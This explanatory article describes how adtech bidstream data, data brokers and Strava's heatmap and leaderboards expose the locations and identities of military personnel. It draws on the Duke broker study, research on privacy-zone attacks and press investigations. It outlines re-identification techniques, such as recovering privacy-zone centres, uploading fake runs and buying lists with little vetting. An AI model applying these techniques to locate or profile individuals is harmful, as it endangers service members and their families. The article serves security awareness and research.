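# Profiling Military Personnel from Consumer Data with AI

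## What data do service members leave behind, and who collects it?

Profiling military personnel from consumer data means using records that companies gathered for other purposes to work out who serves in an armed force, where they live and work, and how they spend their days. The records come from advertising, payments, navigation, fitness tracking and social media. Service members carry the same phones and use the same apps as civilians, so companies collect their data too. An intelligence service that once needed an agent near a base can now buy some of the same information from another continent. In May 2026, *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* (Satter, 2026) reported that US military officials had received accounts of this happening to American forces in war zones.

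Consumer data exhaust means the records that phones, apps, cards and websites produce as a by-product of ordinary use. A digital footprint is broader and covers everything recorded about a person in digital form, by that person or by others, including a cousin's wedding photos and a regimental newsletter. A profile is a set of records and inferences about one person that have been joined together. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, warned in *Information Environment* (2025) that artificial intelligence, machine learning and data mining make it possible to join them faster and more accurately.

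### One phone, one day

A hypothetical sergeant lives off base with a partner and a child. The sergeant's phone is a personal device, meaning any device, such as a phone or watch, that the service member owns and the armed forces do not manage.

When a sergeant opens a weather app that has permission to read the phone's location, the app's developer receives that location. Several companies the sergeant has never heard of may receive it too, because developers build apps partly from ready-made code libraries called software development kits, or SDKs. Android grants permissions to the whole app, so an advertising SDK inside the weather app can read the location that the sergeant shared to get a forecast.

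*Your Signal, Their Data* (Girish, Reardon and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 SDKs linked to wireless scanning and found them in 9,976 Android apps. The researchers ran nearly all of these apps on modified phones to see what data left the device. About 86% of the apps collected at least one sensitive item, such as GPS coordinates, an email address or a device identifier. The researchers chose apps that contained these SDKs, so the figure does not describe Android apps in general, and they did not test iPhones.

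On the drive to work, the sergeant's phone connects to one mast after another. The mobile operator has to know roughly where the phone is to route calls to it, so this location record exists even if the sergeant has installed no apps. According to The Record's *Supreme Court rules FCC fines punishing telecom giants for sharing location data*, the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), alleged that the big American carriers sold customers' locations to aggregators, who passed them on to data brokers. The FCC fined the carriers nearly $200 million in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's procedure in June 2026, but Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reports that the justices treated the fines as statements of the regulator's view, which leaves the underlying dispute open. Verizon has said that it shut its programme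 down.

Phones that stay on at military bases produce location data, which can end up with data brokers. The heise online report *Media research* found that a US data broker's free sample of 3.6 billion location points included points from devices at US and NATO bases in Germany.

After work the sergeant goes running with a fitness watch. The app records the route to measure the distance, and if the account shares its activities, other people can see the route too. In March 2026 a French naval officer recorded a run on the deck of the aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle*. The shared activity revealed the ship's position in the Mediterranean, according to Marino's *Commercial location data and military exposure*.

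When a service member pays by card at a shopping centre, the card company records the time, the shop and the amount. The shop may also have Bluetooth beacons, small transmitters at fixed spots that broadcast an identifying code. An app that picks up the code can work out which store the phone is in. The Wi-Fi networks in range can also reveal the phone's position without GPS, because access points rarely move and public and commercial databases list where they are.

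Other people's equipment also collects data on service members. *Information Environment* (Kirschbaum, 2025), GAO testimony to the Senate, cites a scheme that divides this kind of collection into five pathways: online, electronic, financial, visual-physical and travel. Street cameras and smart doorbells belong to the visual-physical pathway, and they record service members whether or not their phones are on. A phone's overnight location can indicate its owner's home address, which land and voter registers in many places link to a name. No phone setting affects those registers.

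### From a free game to a buyer

Suppose the sergeant also played a free game at lunch. The phone has a mobile advertising ID (MAID), a resettable code that lets advertisers recognise the same device across apps. When the game has an advertising slot to fill, an SDK packs the ID and other details into a bid request and sends it to an exchange, an online marketplace for such slots. The exchange forwards the request to many bidders, whose software decides in a fraction of a second what the slot is worth. The winner's advertisement appears on the screen, but the losing bidders have also received the data. The data about a device and its user that an exchange sends to bidders each time it auctions a slot is called the bidstream.

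The *Mobilewalla Complaint*, which the US Federal Trade Commission brought against the data broker Mobilewalla, lists the contents of a bid request as the advertising ID, the time, the name of the app or website, the device's maker and, if the user had location sharing turned on, the precise location. The blog post *Everyone knows your location* traced one request from a phone game. The phone's IP address, its location and the time went to the advertising network Unity, then to a bidder, Moloco Ads, and then to the betting company Bwin, whose advertisement appeared. The location was accurate only to the postal district, which the author guessed was because the phone was on Wi-Fi and had no SIM card.

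Exchanges forbid bidders to keep the data for purposes other than advertising. The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla kept it anyway, including data from auctions it had lost. By the company's own estimate, about 60% of its consumer data between January 2018 and June 2020 came from exchanges. The FTC has since barred it from collecting auction data for anything except bidding. Separately, FTC staff reported expert warnings that few technical controls, if any, prevent losing bidders from keeping the data they receive. The staff wrote that a single bid request may reach dozens of bidders, while *New data set reveals 40,000 apps behind location tracking*, by the German news site Netzpolitik, puts the number at hundreds or thousands of companies. The difference hardly matters for security, because one bidder that ignores the rules is enough to put the data at risk.

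Mobilewalla is a data broker, a company that collects, infers and sells data about people with whom it has no direct dealings. According to Sherman's *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too* (2026), there are thousands of brokers, and besides locations they sell information on income, debts, prescriptions, religion and marital status. One broker, X-Mode, got data from its own SDK in other companies' apps, from two apps it published itself, and from other aggregators, according to the FTC's *X-Mode Social, Inc.; Public Comment* (2024). Its customers included marketers, retailers, private contractors working on national security, and other brokers. A data point from the sergeant's game may therefore be sold several times, and the early sellers may not know who ends up with it.

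App makers may not know either. Netzpolitik's reporters obtained a US broker's free sample covering a single day in the summer of 2024. It held 380 million locations from some 40,000 apps, tied to 47 million advertising IDs, or about eight locations per ID. None of the app makers the reporters had confronted reported any business with the broker. The locations from the larger group of apps were rough and apparently derived from IP addresses. Those from a smaller group, including a popular weather app and a flight tracker, were precise.

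Buyers can purchase a ready-made surveillance system instead of processing the raw files themselves. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) documents one that the company Penlink sells, which monitors hundreds of millions of people using data bought from apps and digital advertising.

A single location point from a lunchtime game reveals very little by itself. It becomes useful because the same advertising ID is attached to points from the morning weather check and from where the phone stays overnight. Over weeks, the points show a pattern of life, the regular times and places of a person's or unit's activity. Linking these nameless records to the person they describe is called re-identification. According to the FTC's complaint, some brokers advertise this as a service, matching advertising IDs to names and street addresses. The sergeant can reset the ID, but that separates new data from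 old only if nobody has linked the old ID to a permanent identifier. Girish and colleagues found that 19% of the SDKs they studied linked resettable identifiers to persistent ones.

### Four sources of exposure

The most familiar source is what service members post online, such as photographs, running routes and job titles on networking sites. They publish this information by choice or by leaving a sharing setting unchanged, and a commander can order them to stop.

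Devices emit data without their users choosing to post anything. This data includes bid requests, Wi-Fi scans, connections to phone masts, and the signals that ships and aircraft send out about their route, position and speed. Kirschbaum described a scenario in which an official on the way to a conference downloads a video game to keep a child busy, and the game has access to the phone's location, contacts, camera and microphone.

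Brokers also compile records that may not come from the phone, such as purchases and register entries, and add their own guesses about income or family. GAO notes that researchers at Duke University bought data on US service members for as little as 12.5 cents a person.

Family, friends and the armed forces themselves also publish information about service members. GAO's investigators used an identifier in a Pentagon press release about a service member who had finished a training course to find family photographs and a date of birth. They also found support groups where relatives of deployed sailors shared photos and messages. In a private social media group, an aircraft carrier's public affairs team had posted the composition of squadrons and news of promotions, with ranks and pictures.

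The distinction between these sources matters because a remedy for one often does nothing about another. A ban on posting, for example, does not change the data in the bidstream. Digital abstention, which means giving up devices, apps or accounts to leave no usable digital footprint, can stop a person's own posts and the data their phone sends, but not the data that comes from a spouse's account, a land register or a press office.

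### What joining does

GAO built a hypothetical scenario about an aircraft carrier from pieces of information that are mostly harmless on their own. A news article announces the deployment and mentions the crew's new commercial Wi-Fi, a press release confirms the port visits, ship-tracking websites show the carrier's positions, and relatives post pictures from the dock. Together, these let an adversary predict the ship's route and connect sailors with their families. GAO's investigators found much of the material online. Pentagon officials who reviewed the scenario called it realistic and said they had seen family members targeted during deployments.

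Records can be joined because they overlap. If one record has a time and a place but no name, and another has a name and an address, the place they share connects them. The result can disclose something that neither record contained, such as that the person at a given address went to a particular base every weekday until last Tuesday. The match can also be wrong, because people lend phones and share houses, and a false match looks the same in a database as a true one.

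Operations security (OPSEC) is the military practice of keeping adversaries from learning unclassified details that reveal plans or positions. It depends on someone judging in advance which details matter. Consumer data makes that judgement very hard, because the person making it never sees most of the records and cannot know what a buyer will combine them with.

How much data an adversary has to combine depends on the target. Most bases already appear on maps, and phone data mainly adds information about how people use them. In *All you need to know about how adtech data exposes the EU*, Netzpolitik counted 9,600 location points from 543 devices inside NATO's Brussels headquarters, whose address is public, in data from a few weeks of 2024 and 2025.

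A unit is harder to find because it moves. A single device can be enough, as on the *Charles de Gaulle*, if the observer knows which unit the device is travelling with. To find a named person, the observer has to re-identify them in the data, and predicting where they will be also requires their pattern of life. Using free samples, Netzpolitik and its partners identified five people who work or have worked for the EU, three of them in senior positions, and found their home addresses. A map with hundreds of dots on a headquarters does not by itself identify anyone, and news stories about such data do not always distinguish between showing locations and identifying people.

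### Exposure, exploitation and effect

Claims about consumer data and military harm differ in strength. The weakest is exposure, which means that an adversary could obtain the data. Exploitation is stronger and means that an adversary used the data. The strongest is effect, which means that this use changed an outcome.

Journalists and researchers can establish exposure on their own by obtaining a sample of the data and looking for barracks in it. The German and Belgian datasets are evidence of exposure. Proving exploitation requires evidence of what the adversary did, such as a captured file, an intercepted message or an official account based on one. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, made a claim of exploitation in 2026 when it said it had received threat reports about commercial location data, though it did not name the country responsible.

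It is much harder to show that phone data affected an attack. A missile strike on a base that has been on public maps for decades is not, by itself, evidence that the data guided it. One would have to show that the attacker would have chosen a different time, building or person without the data. Neither attackers nor the forces they hit have much reason to publish that, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

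## What did Strava's heatmap reveal, and why do such leaks recur?

The best-known exposure of military personnel through consumer data began with a heatmap published by Strava, a San Francisco company. Its app records runs, rides and other exercise by GPS, and users share the results on its social network. Strava released a new version of its global heatmap on 1 November 2017. The map showed no names, and a path glowed brighter the more often people had exercised along it. According to Bicycle Retailer's *Strava releases updated Global Heatmap* (2017), the map had six times as much data as the first version, from 2015. road.cc (2017) reported that the data covered more than a billion activities by over ten million people, with three trillion GPS points.

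The military activity visible on the map went unnoticed for almost three months. On 27 January 2018 Nathan Ruser, a student of international security at the Australian National University, posted images of it on Twitter. They appeared to show American forward operating bases in Afghanistan, Turkish patrols in Syria, and a guard's route in the part of Syria where Russian forces operated. Other people joined in over the weekend, and *The Strava Heat Map and the End of Secrets* (Hsu, 2018) reported that they had picked out a French base in Niger, an Italian one in Djibouti and sites they attributed to the CIA. Ruser put the number of GPS points at 13 trillion, more than four times Strava's own figure.

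### Why a map without names exposed bases

Aggregation hides individuals by combining their data with other people's. Millions of jogs in New York's Central Park merge on the map, so nobody can pick out a single runner. On a remote base, foreign soldiers may be the only people with fitness watches, so their routes are not hidden among those of other users. Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) pointed out that one soldier's patrol path could appear on the same map as the Central Park joggers. In the Yemeni city of Aden, the only noticeable activity was at a site where the United Arab Emirates had reportedly deployed Patriot air-defence missiles.

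This worked only for forces whose members used the app. Bellingcat found very little activity at one of the largest Russian camps near the Ukrainian border, although thousands of soldiers had passed through it, so a dark patch on the map did not prove that a place was empty. *Data and Defense*, by the open-source research group DFRLab, did find clear patterns at Russian bases in Syria and Tajikistan. Bright patches could also come from civilian activity, such as the Burning Man festival, which produced a geometric pattern in the Nevada desert.

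Local reporters or satellite images had already revealed most of the "secret" bases. The map added the paths that people took inside the bases and how often they took them. Its data stopped in September 2017, so nobody could use it to follow a patrol live. Hsu found no evidence that anyone had used the map to do harm.

### From a place to a name

The names came from Strava's segment leaderboards, which are separate from the heatmap. Users can define a stretch of road or track as a "segment", and the app ranks everyone who has covered it, usually with a name, a date and a link to a profile. When a segment is inside a military base, its leaderboard is a partial list of the people who exercise there.

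DFRLab followed such links and found profiles with photographs of the users and their families, lists of friends and, in some cases, the users' real names. Paul Dietrich, a researcher and activist, said that he had used public Strava data to follow a French soldier home from an overseas deployment. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control specialist at the Middlebury Institute, described how the same method could also find places. In his scenario, Chinese analysts identify a soldier at a known Taiwanese missile base, then discover an unknown one when the soldier is posted there.

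### Strava's defence and what it changed

Strava first responded that the map was aggregated and anonymised. In a statement printed in *How a Fitness Tracking App Exposed U.S. Military Secrets* (Meyer, 2018), the company added that the map excluded activities marked private and zones that users had chosen to hide. Strava's chief executive, James Quarles, acknowledged that soldiers and aid workers might have drawn attention to sensitive places by sharing activity where few other people did.

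University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Strava Fitness App's Global Heatmap Reveals Sensitive Locations* (2018) noted that the app sent activities to the heatmap unless the user opted out. The app had a "Private By Default" setting, but it was off until the user turned it on. Experts disagreed about who was to blame. The military historian Lynette Nusbacher faulted the armed forces for poor training, while Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security thought Strava should take the map down until it had removed the sensitive data.

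Strava made the opt-out easier to find by the end of February, as Engadget's *Strava simplified how to opt out of its heat map data collection* (2018) reported. Larger changes followed in March, after pressure from US lawmakers. According to IAPP's *Strava updates heat map operations for greater privacy*, the company would rebuild the map every month, remove data that users had since made private, and show only areas that several people had used. Only registered users would see street-level detail. C4ISRNET's *What is the half-life on a map?* (2018) relayed the criticism that anyone could register. Strava did not say how many people had to use a route before it appeared.

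In August 2021 Strava began letting users hide the start and end of every activity, wherever it took place, or hide the whole map. DC Rainmaker (2021), a sports-technology review site, called the change arguably the company's biggest privacy shift in years. Hiding the whole map also kept the activity off the heatmap, according to Canadian Cycling Magazine's *New Strava update lets users hide more data and maps*.

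Strava later weakened one protection. It had said in 2018 that the heatmap left out hidden zones, but in August 2022 it announced that it would include data from inside those zones in its aggregated data if the user had shared the activity with followers or the public.

### How well did the protections work?

Researchers have tested the hidden zones since 2018. A user marks a home or workplace, and the app removes the part of each route near it, so that a run seems to start a few streets away. Hassan, Hussain and Bates collected 21 million public Strava posts, made by three million users over a month, for *Analysis of Privacy Protections in Fitness Tracking Social Networks* (2018). They found that 16.5% of the users had a hidden zone.

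Strava drew each privacy zone as a circle centred on the protected address and offered only five sizes. Routes that left the zone in different directions broke off at different points on the circle's edge, and three such points determine the circle and its centre. The researchers' program found the protected location for 84% of users with a zone, and for 95.1% of those who were at least moderately active, because each extra run could add another point. Strava and two other companies acknowledged the flaw and adopted one or more of the proposed fixes.

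One fix was to shift the circle at random, so that finding its middle no longer gave away the address. But Strava still published the full length of each run, including the stretch hidden from the map, so an observer could work out how far the user had gone inside the zone. The street layout limits where a stretch of that length can have started. *A Run a Day Won't Keep the Hacker Away* (Dhondt, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) compared these distances across many runs and looked for the spot that fitted them best.

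The researchers analysed 1.4 million activities by 4,000 randomly sampled users. Only 461 of these users had a hidden zone, and the researchers had no list of the addresses those zones hid. They therefore took 4,689 places where users repeatedly started or finished activities without hiding them, drew artificial zones around these places, and tried to locate each one to within about 23 metres. They succeeded 85% of the time with a 200-metre zone, 55% with a one-kilometre zone, and 39% with a 1,600-metre zone, the largest Strava offered.

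Rounding off the published distances was the most effective remedy, but athletes use these apps because they want exact distances. Relive, another app, resisted the attack because it deleted the hidden stretch, which made its users' runs look shorter than they were. According to SoS-VO's *Popular Fitness Apps Leak Location Data Even When Users Set Privacy Zones*, the researchers said the problem remained largely unresolved after they told the companies about it.

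In *Heat Marks the Spot*, Childs, Nolting and Das (2023) tested whether Strava's heatmap could reveal where users live. In Arkansas, Ohio and North Carolina, they found 143,799 places where a bright line left the road and stopped at a house. They also matched 11,165 Strava users to voter registers to get their home addresses. For 31.7% of these users, the registered home was within 100 metres of one of the endpoints. The researchers estimated that the chance of such a match was 37.5% for a user with 308 activities, the average.

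That figure is easy to overinterpret, because a town may have many endpoints, some homes will be near one by coincidence, and the map does not show which endpoint belongs to whom. An attacker would still have to check them one by one. The researchers inspected 20 matches by hand and confirmed 17. More worryingly, private accounts gave users no protection, because the heatmap could include their data too.

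Strava answered in Canadian Cycling Magazine's *Strava Heatmaps might be giving away more information than you think* that the map shows heat in an area only if several people have been active there. Both statements can be true if the "area" is larger than one driveway.

None of these teams studied soldiers. However, the 2022 attack worked better where streets were sparse and the 2023 attack relied on few other users being active nearby, both of which are true of many bases.

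### What users can do now, and how many do it

In 2026, Strava users can make their profile or an activity private, hide an activity's map or heart rate, block other users, and hide up to 1,600 metres around an address. A separate setting lets them keep their activities out of the heatmap. The heatmap now covers a rolling 12 months and gives older activities less weight, according to the5krunner's *Strava Heatmaps vs Competition* (2026). Strava's privacy policy still allows the company to build the heatmap from users' activities, as ConductAtlas' *Activities used to generate Global Heatmap* (2026) recorded in June.

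Most people don't use the privacy controls. *From Options to Action* (Ioannou, Aktypi and Athanasopoulos, 2026) examined 197,873 records from public leaderboards on Strava and its rival Garmin Connect. Only 36.4% belonged to private profiles. In a sample of 19,200 Strava activities, about 2% hid details such as the map or heart rate. People who keep everything private never appear on a leaderboard, so these numbers overstate how exposed users are in general. But the researchers also surveyed 182 people separately, and only 39.6% said they restricted who could see their profile.

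Ioannou and colleagues detected which activities had hidden zones using the same mismatch in distances that Dhondt and colleagues had reported in 2022. Strava was evidently still publishing those distances when Ioannou's team collected its data.

### The later cases

After 2018, investigators relied less on the heatmap and more on user profiles. *Running Into Open Secrets*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, recounts that in 2022 the Israeli organisation FakeReporter revealed a breach that singled out 100 people at six secret Israeli bases. In 2024 the newspaper Haaretz alerted Israeli officials to a Strava user called "Kevin D", who seemed to have completed 60 runs at 30 military bases in four days.

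Two reporters for Le Monde invented a Strava user called Kevin D and uploaded fabricated runs for him, because the app would then show them other people who had exercised in the same places. They used this method to identify individual Israeli soldiers who were fighting in Gaza, without having to break into anything.

The same series, StravaLeaks, found bodyguards of the French, American and Russian presidents. The reporters started with 150 profiles at a US Secret Service training ground and used other public data to confirm that 26 belonged to members of President Biden's protection team. Guards travel ahead of a president and go running, so the reporters could then anticipate where he would stay. At the French nuclear submarine base in Brest, the reporters found users who recorded often on land but had gaps of about two months, which suggested that these users were submariners on patrol.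 One user's posts supported the guess.

The reporters' method did not work in every country. Strava is not used in China, too few British and Turkish bodyguards had accounts, and the German chancellor had no isolated house or training ground where only guards would run. The method needs a place where nearly everyone who exercises is a person of interest, and a fenced military base is close to ideal.

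In spring 2026, The i Paper found nearly 520 people who worked at sensitive British military sites and had shared their exercise publicly, according to Layton in *UK military base locations leaked through running app*. Since January, 110 people had recorded runs at Faslane, the home of Britain's nuclear-armed submarines. Layton writes that reporters traced one of them to a particular submarine, but Sky News' *'It beggars belief'* (2026) says only that the paper claimed the information could reveal which one.

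The Ministry of Defence replied that fitness apps were not an operational threat and that the locations of its bases were public. The locations are public, but the complaint was about exposing who works there and where they go next. Staff at RAF Akrotiri in Cyprus and at Diego Garcia were also identifiable, and Iran had targeted both bases during the war.

The officer's run on the *Charles de Gaulle* in March is the only case here in which the location itself was news. A case involving Belgian personnel followed in September 2026.

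The counts are a poor guide to which force is most careless, because they depend on how many sites the investigators chose, how long they looked and how popular the app is in each country. They are better treated as minimums, since they include only the people the investigators found.

### Why the leaks recur

Such leaks recur partly because one lapse in a large crew can reveal a ship's position. Suppose a ship has 2,000 people aboard, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing a run publicly during a voyage, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. A navy could persuade 99.9% of its sailors not to share runs publicly and still expect most ships of that size to reveal their position. A list of 520 people requires many more lapses, and the habits of ordinary users help explain those.

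Default settings probably explain much of those habits. Strava makes activities public by default, and Dhondt and colleagues note that most users keep the setting. Hassan and colleagues surveyed eight fitness services in 2018 and found that only Garmin Connect made activities private by default. In the 2026 study, fewer than half the profiles on every Strava leaderboard were private, while on many Garmin leaderboards the share was close to half or higher. The two services attract different people, and a private activity is not the same thing as a private profile, so this comparison is only suggestive.

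The survey supports the idea that people mostly do not think about the settings. Across all the controls they did not use, respondents said 754 times that they had not known about the control, 367 times that they had thought it unnecessary, and only 129 times that it would limit what the app could do.

That last number is evidence against social reward as the main cause, though it does not rule it out. Private activities don't appear on leaderboards, and hiding a zone can remove a runner from a segment's rankings. About a quarter of the leaderboard records came from people who had made their profile private but left the activity public, presumably so that they could compete. This is a bad compromise for a soldier at a small base, because the public activity contains the location.

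Staff turnover is a plausible reason the leaks recur, but none of these studies measured it. Recruits arrive with accounts they opened as civilians, and someone who enlisted in 2024 did not receive a warning issued in 2018. Old accounts also keep their history, and Le Monde's reporters could map up to a decade of a user's activity. Turnover cannot be the full explanation, though, because presidential bodyguards, who are not new recruits, made the same mistake.

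Weak enforcement looks more important. The British ministry offers its personnel guidance but does not regard the danger as an operational threat, so commanders have little reason to check anyone's account. GIJN describes the Israeli military as similarly relaxed about Strava before the Hamas attack of October 2023. In the United States, the defence secretary ordered a review within days of Ruser's posts, and tighter rules on location-tracking devices came later that year. Sébastien Bourdon, one of the Le Monde reporters, thought Strava's privacy settings were "actually quite good", but the people he was looking for had not used them.

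Better habits would not have prevented every leak. The Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money reported that the servers of Polarsteps, an app for recording and sharing trips, gave out more data than users could see. Strava had a milder form of the same fault, in the distances that undermined its hidden zones. In both cases, the screen did not show users everything that other people could find out, so a commander could inspect a sailor's phone, find every setting correct, and still miss a leak.

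## What can a buyer learn about service members from data brokers?

Data brokers sell ready-made lists of service members with their home addresses and phone numbers, so a buyer doesn't have to choose a base and look for people who exercise there, as an investigator using Strava does. Brokers also sell location data, which shows where phones have been but does not name their owners.

The fullest evidence about the lists comes from *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (Sherman, Barton and colleagues, 2023), a year-long Duke University study that the US Military Academy at West Point funded. The researchers examined what data American brokers sell about the armed forces and whether a foreign government could obtain it.

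### What the brokers advertised

The researchers took 533 brokers from the public registers of Vermont and California and used a program to search their websites for words such as "military", which appeared more than 7,000 times, and "veteran", which appeared 6,776 times. These totals count every mention, so they do not show how many brokers sell military data. Brokers advertised lists called "Hard Core Military Families" and "Active Military Personnel in Alabama", and one claimed to have 18 million veterans on file. Another sold data on the restaurants, churches and households around bases.

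Customers can often choose what a list contains. One broker sent the researchers a menu of about 740 fields. Another offered about 400, including whether a person smoked, liked guns or had air conditioning. It charged half a cent per person to add data on interest in gambling, and another half cent for data on foreign investments.

### How brokers checked their customers

The team contacted 12 brokers from a newly registered US web domain with a deliberately vague name. They gave only their first names, said they were doing market research on consumer data and military personnel, and mentioned Duke only if asked. They had not sought the university's approval to use deception, so they did not invent a company or a cover story. They numbered the brokers instead of naming them because some consider their sales process confidential.

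Five of the 12 brokers ran no check beyond asking for payment details. Six required a phone call before a sale, which seemed to be partly a check and partly a sales pitch. Broker 2 said it dealt only with "verified" companies, and Broker 5 doubted that the researchers' group was a legitimate organisation. Two others wanted a non-disclosure agreement, which the researchers would not sign.

Some of the checks were easy to avoid. Broker 4 wanted to verify the team's identity by phone, but dropped the requirement when the team agreed to pay by wire transfer instead of credit card. Broker 3 asked to see the advertising the team planned to send to people on the list. The researchers replied that they would not contact anyone, and Broker 3 sold them the data anyway. Broker 1 broke off contact after the team accidentally used a card that had been flagged for fraud. Sherman and colleagues concluded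 that some brokers' checks are more about getting paid than identifying the customer. *Data Brokers and Security* (Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats, 2020), a report for a NATO research centre, had already warned that brokers often sold data "without significant screening".

The researchers then bought data from Brokers 3, 4 and 6 again, this time using a web domain ending in .asia and an internet address in Singapore. A salesperson at Broker 4 complained that the company could not vet a customer with a .asia domain, and refused to include income or credit data. The broker sold the other fields and later suggested that the team buy 100,000 records at once.

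This was a weaker test of a foreign buyer than it first appears. The three brokers had already sold to the team with few questions, so they were not a representative sample. The payment forms carried Duke's postal address, and the .asia website disclosed the link to Duke, though the researchers had no sign that any broker had looked at the site. The test shows that a foreign-looking web address did not stop a sale, but it does not show that a broker would have accepted money from a foreign bank.

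An intelligence service, however, could lie, and it could avoid the .asia problem by setting up an American front company. Justin Sherman, the lead author, told The Record that the study was "kind of the floor" of what a foreign actor could do.

### What the researchers bought

The team bought eight datasets with 49,999 records in all, for a little over $10,000. Every dataset identified people by name and included their home and email addresses. The table shows what else each one contained.

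| Broker | Domain | People listed | Additional fields | Records | Price per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | US | Active duty | Branch or agency | 5,000 | $0.20 |
| 3 | US | Military or veterans' households | None | 5,000 | $0.20 |
| 3 | US | Service members | 15 health conditions | 15,000 | $0.22 |
| 4 | US | Active duty | Mobile number | 5,000 | $0.125 |
| 6 | US | Active duty in Washington, Maryland and Virginia | Politics, religion, income, net worth, credit rating, marital status, children | 4,951 | $0.21 |
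| 3 | .asia | Active duty and veterans in the same area | Mobile number | 5,000 | $0.32 |
| 4 | .asia | Active duty and veterans | Mobile number, age, marital status, home value, interest in gambling | 5,000 | $0.12 |
| 6 | .asia | Active duty and veterans in the same area and near three bases | Net worth, credit rating, religion, ethnicity, children's ages and sexes | 5,048 | $0.25 |

Sensitive data cost hardly any more than contact details. Broker 3 charged 20 cents for a name and address, and less than two cents more for a record that also covered conditions such as diabetes and migraine. Some brokers refused certain sales. Broker 6 would not sell health data on members of the armed forces, but it sold their credit ratings and net worth to a buyer using a .asia domain, which Broker 4 would not do. A buyer refused by one broker could therefore try another.

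Broker 6's advertised price for basic contact records was six cents each for orders of 100,000 and one cent each for orders of at least 1.5 million. The broker claimed to have email addresses for about 107,000 active-duty service members and 4.25 million veterans, so an order large enough to get the one-cent price would contain mostly veterans. At six cents each, all of the active-duty contacts would have cost about $6,400.

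The brokers' accounts of their sources, which the researchers did not verify, suggest that much of this data did not come from service members' phones. Broker 4 listed military occupational data, on-base housing information, Department of Veterans Affairs mortgage data, charities, new utility connections and prize draw entry forms. Broker 3 said its health data came from medical records, government records, surveys and healthcare directories. All three sellers claimed that people had opted in, but it was unclear how, or whether they knew what they had agreed to.

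### How accurate were the lists?

Nobody knows how many of the records were correct. The researchers did not contact the people on the lists, and the brokers' promises were not much help. Broker 3 guaranteed 90% accuracy, but it seemed to check only the email addresses.

Some of the data looked unreliable. In Broker 6's list for the Washington area, 51% of the supposed active-duty personnel were women, compared with about 17% of the force. The broker recorded 72% as Republicans, compared with 34% in surveys. Sherman and colleagues thought the broker might have collected its data from one segment of the military. Alternatively, some records may have described service members' spouses, which would help explain the high share of women.

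Broker 3's active-duty list included people who worked for civilian agencies, such as the Transportation Security Administration. Its health list showed 11 service members as having Alzheimer's disease and one person as having all 15 conditions. In the list that Broker 6 sold to the buyer with the .asia domain, the number of children sometimes didn't match the ages and sexes given for them.

The lists were also much less complete than a base's personnel roster. The researchers asked Broker 6 to include Fort Bragg in North Carolina, one of the US Army's largest bases. Only 28 of the 5,048 records had an address there, and another 52 were in the neighbouring city of Fayetteville. Quantico, a Marine Corps base in Virginia, had five records.

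How much the errors matter depends on the buyer's purpose. Someone who wants to email thousands of service members, or to find a few dozen with money troubles, can tolerate many bad records. Someone looking for one officer may find an old address or nothing.

The Duke researchers tested whether the data was for sale but did not investigate whether a foreign state had bought any, so their study is evidence of exposure but not of exploitation. They discussed location data with two brokers but bought none. Broker 9 said it did not sell locations around military bases, schools or hospitals, but could not say how large the excluded areas were. Broker 8 was more open to the idea of tracking military personnel and described a database of GPS coordinates that went back three years and stopped five days before the present.

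### From American bases to a factory in Syria

In a 2016 briefing, a contractor showed officials of Joint Special Operations Command what such a database could reveal, according to *Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data to Target US Servicemembers*, a 2026 press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office. The command runs some of the most secret American military missions.

The contractor's analysts had commercial location data in which each phone kept the same identifier as it moved. They could see phones that had been at military facilities in the United States, passed through countries such as Turkey or Canada, and gathered at a disused cement factory in northern Syria. SOFREP's *A Company Discovered It Could Track US Military Operations* notes that American special operations forces and their allies were using the factory as a staging area at the time.

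Wall Street Journal reporters later made the same connection in reverse, starting with phones at the factory and finding the same devices at Fort Bragg and Fort Hood in the United States, according to Popular Science's *Smartphone location data still poses a real security risk for the military*.

Neither search required anyone's name. A single phone at a Syrian factory could belong to anyone, but a group of phones there that had all been at American special operations bases is much more likely to belong to service members.

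However, both searches began with a good clue. The contractor knew which American bases to watch, though these are easy to find on a map, and the newspaper knew about the factory. The published accounts do not include how many other groups of phones looked suspicious but turned out to be harmless, so it is unclear how often an adversary would be misled.

The Pentagon has also bought data from this market. According to a letter published by Senator Ron Wyden's office, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2022 that it bought and searched location data from inside the United States without a warrant. Defence officials had said a year earlier that they had policies to protect their own personnel from such data. The members of Congress who signed the letter considered those policies ineffective and cited the next case as proof.

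### Billions of coordinates from Germany

In 2024 the German site Netzpolitik and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk, later joined by the American magazine WIRED, examined location data from phones in Germany. Meineck and Dachwitz, in *How data brokers sell our location data and jeopardise national security*, explain that the reporters got the data through Datarade, a Berlin marketplace that introduces buyers to brokers and earns a commission on sales. Datarade put them in touch with Datastream Group, a Florida broker, which gave them the data as a free sample to advertise a subscription. The subscription cost about $14,000 a month and offered a stream of locations from millions of phones around the world, almost in real time.

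The sample's 3.6 billion location points were tied to about 11 million device identifiers, an average of about 330 points each. Meineck and Dachwitz write that the sample covered around two months at the end of 2023, while Cox and Mehrotra (2025), in *The Murky Ad-Tech World Powering Surveillance of US Military Personnel*, give the period as one month. Each identifier therefore averaged between five and eleven points a day. These averages are rough because the reporters found that some identifiers and timestamps were wrong. They believed that the sample covered fewer than 11 million devices, which would make the average number of location points per device higher than 330.

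According to CPO Magazine, the reporters looked for devices at 11 military bases in Germany, including air bases where the United States is believed to store nuclear weapons. The national security site Lawfare reports that they followed phones from American barracks to offices, supermarkets, restaurants and bars. They counted 189 devices inside one high-security German military installation and traced four from Ramstein, a US air base, to brothels.

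The reporters also identified several people in the data, some with the help of the phone book and social media. One held a senior security-related position at a German ministry, and another worked for a German intelligence service. heise online adds that a foreign service might try to recruit tradespeople who have access to sensitive sites.

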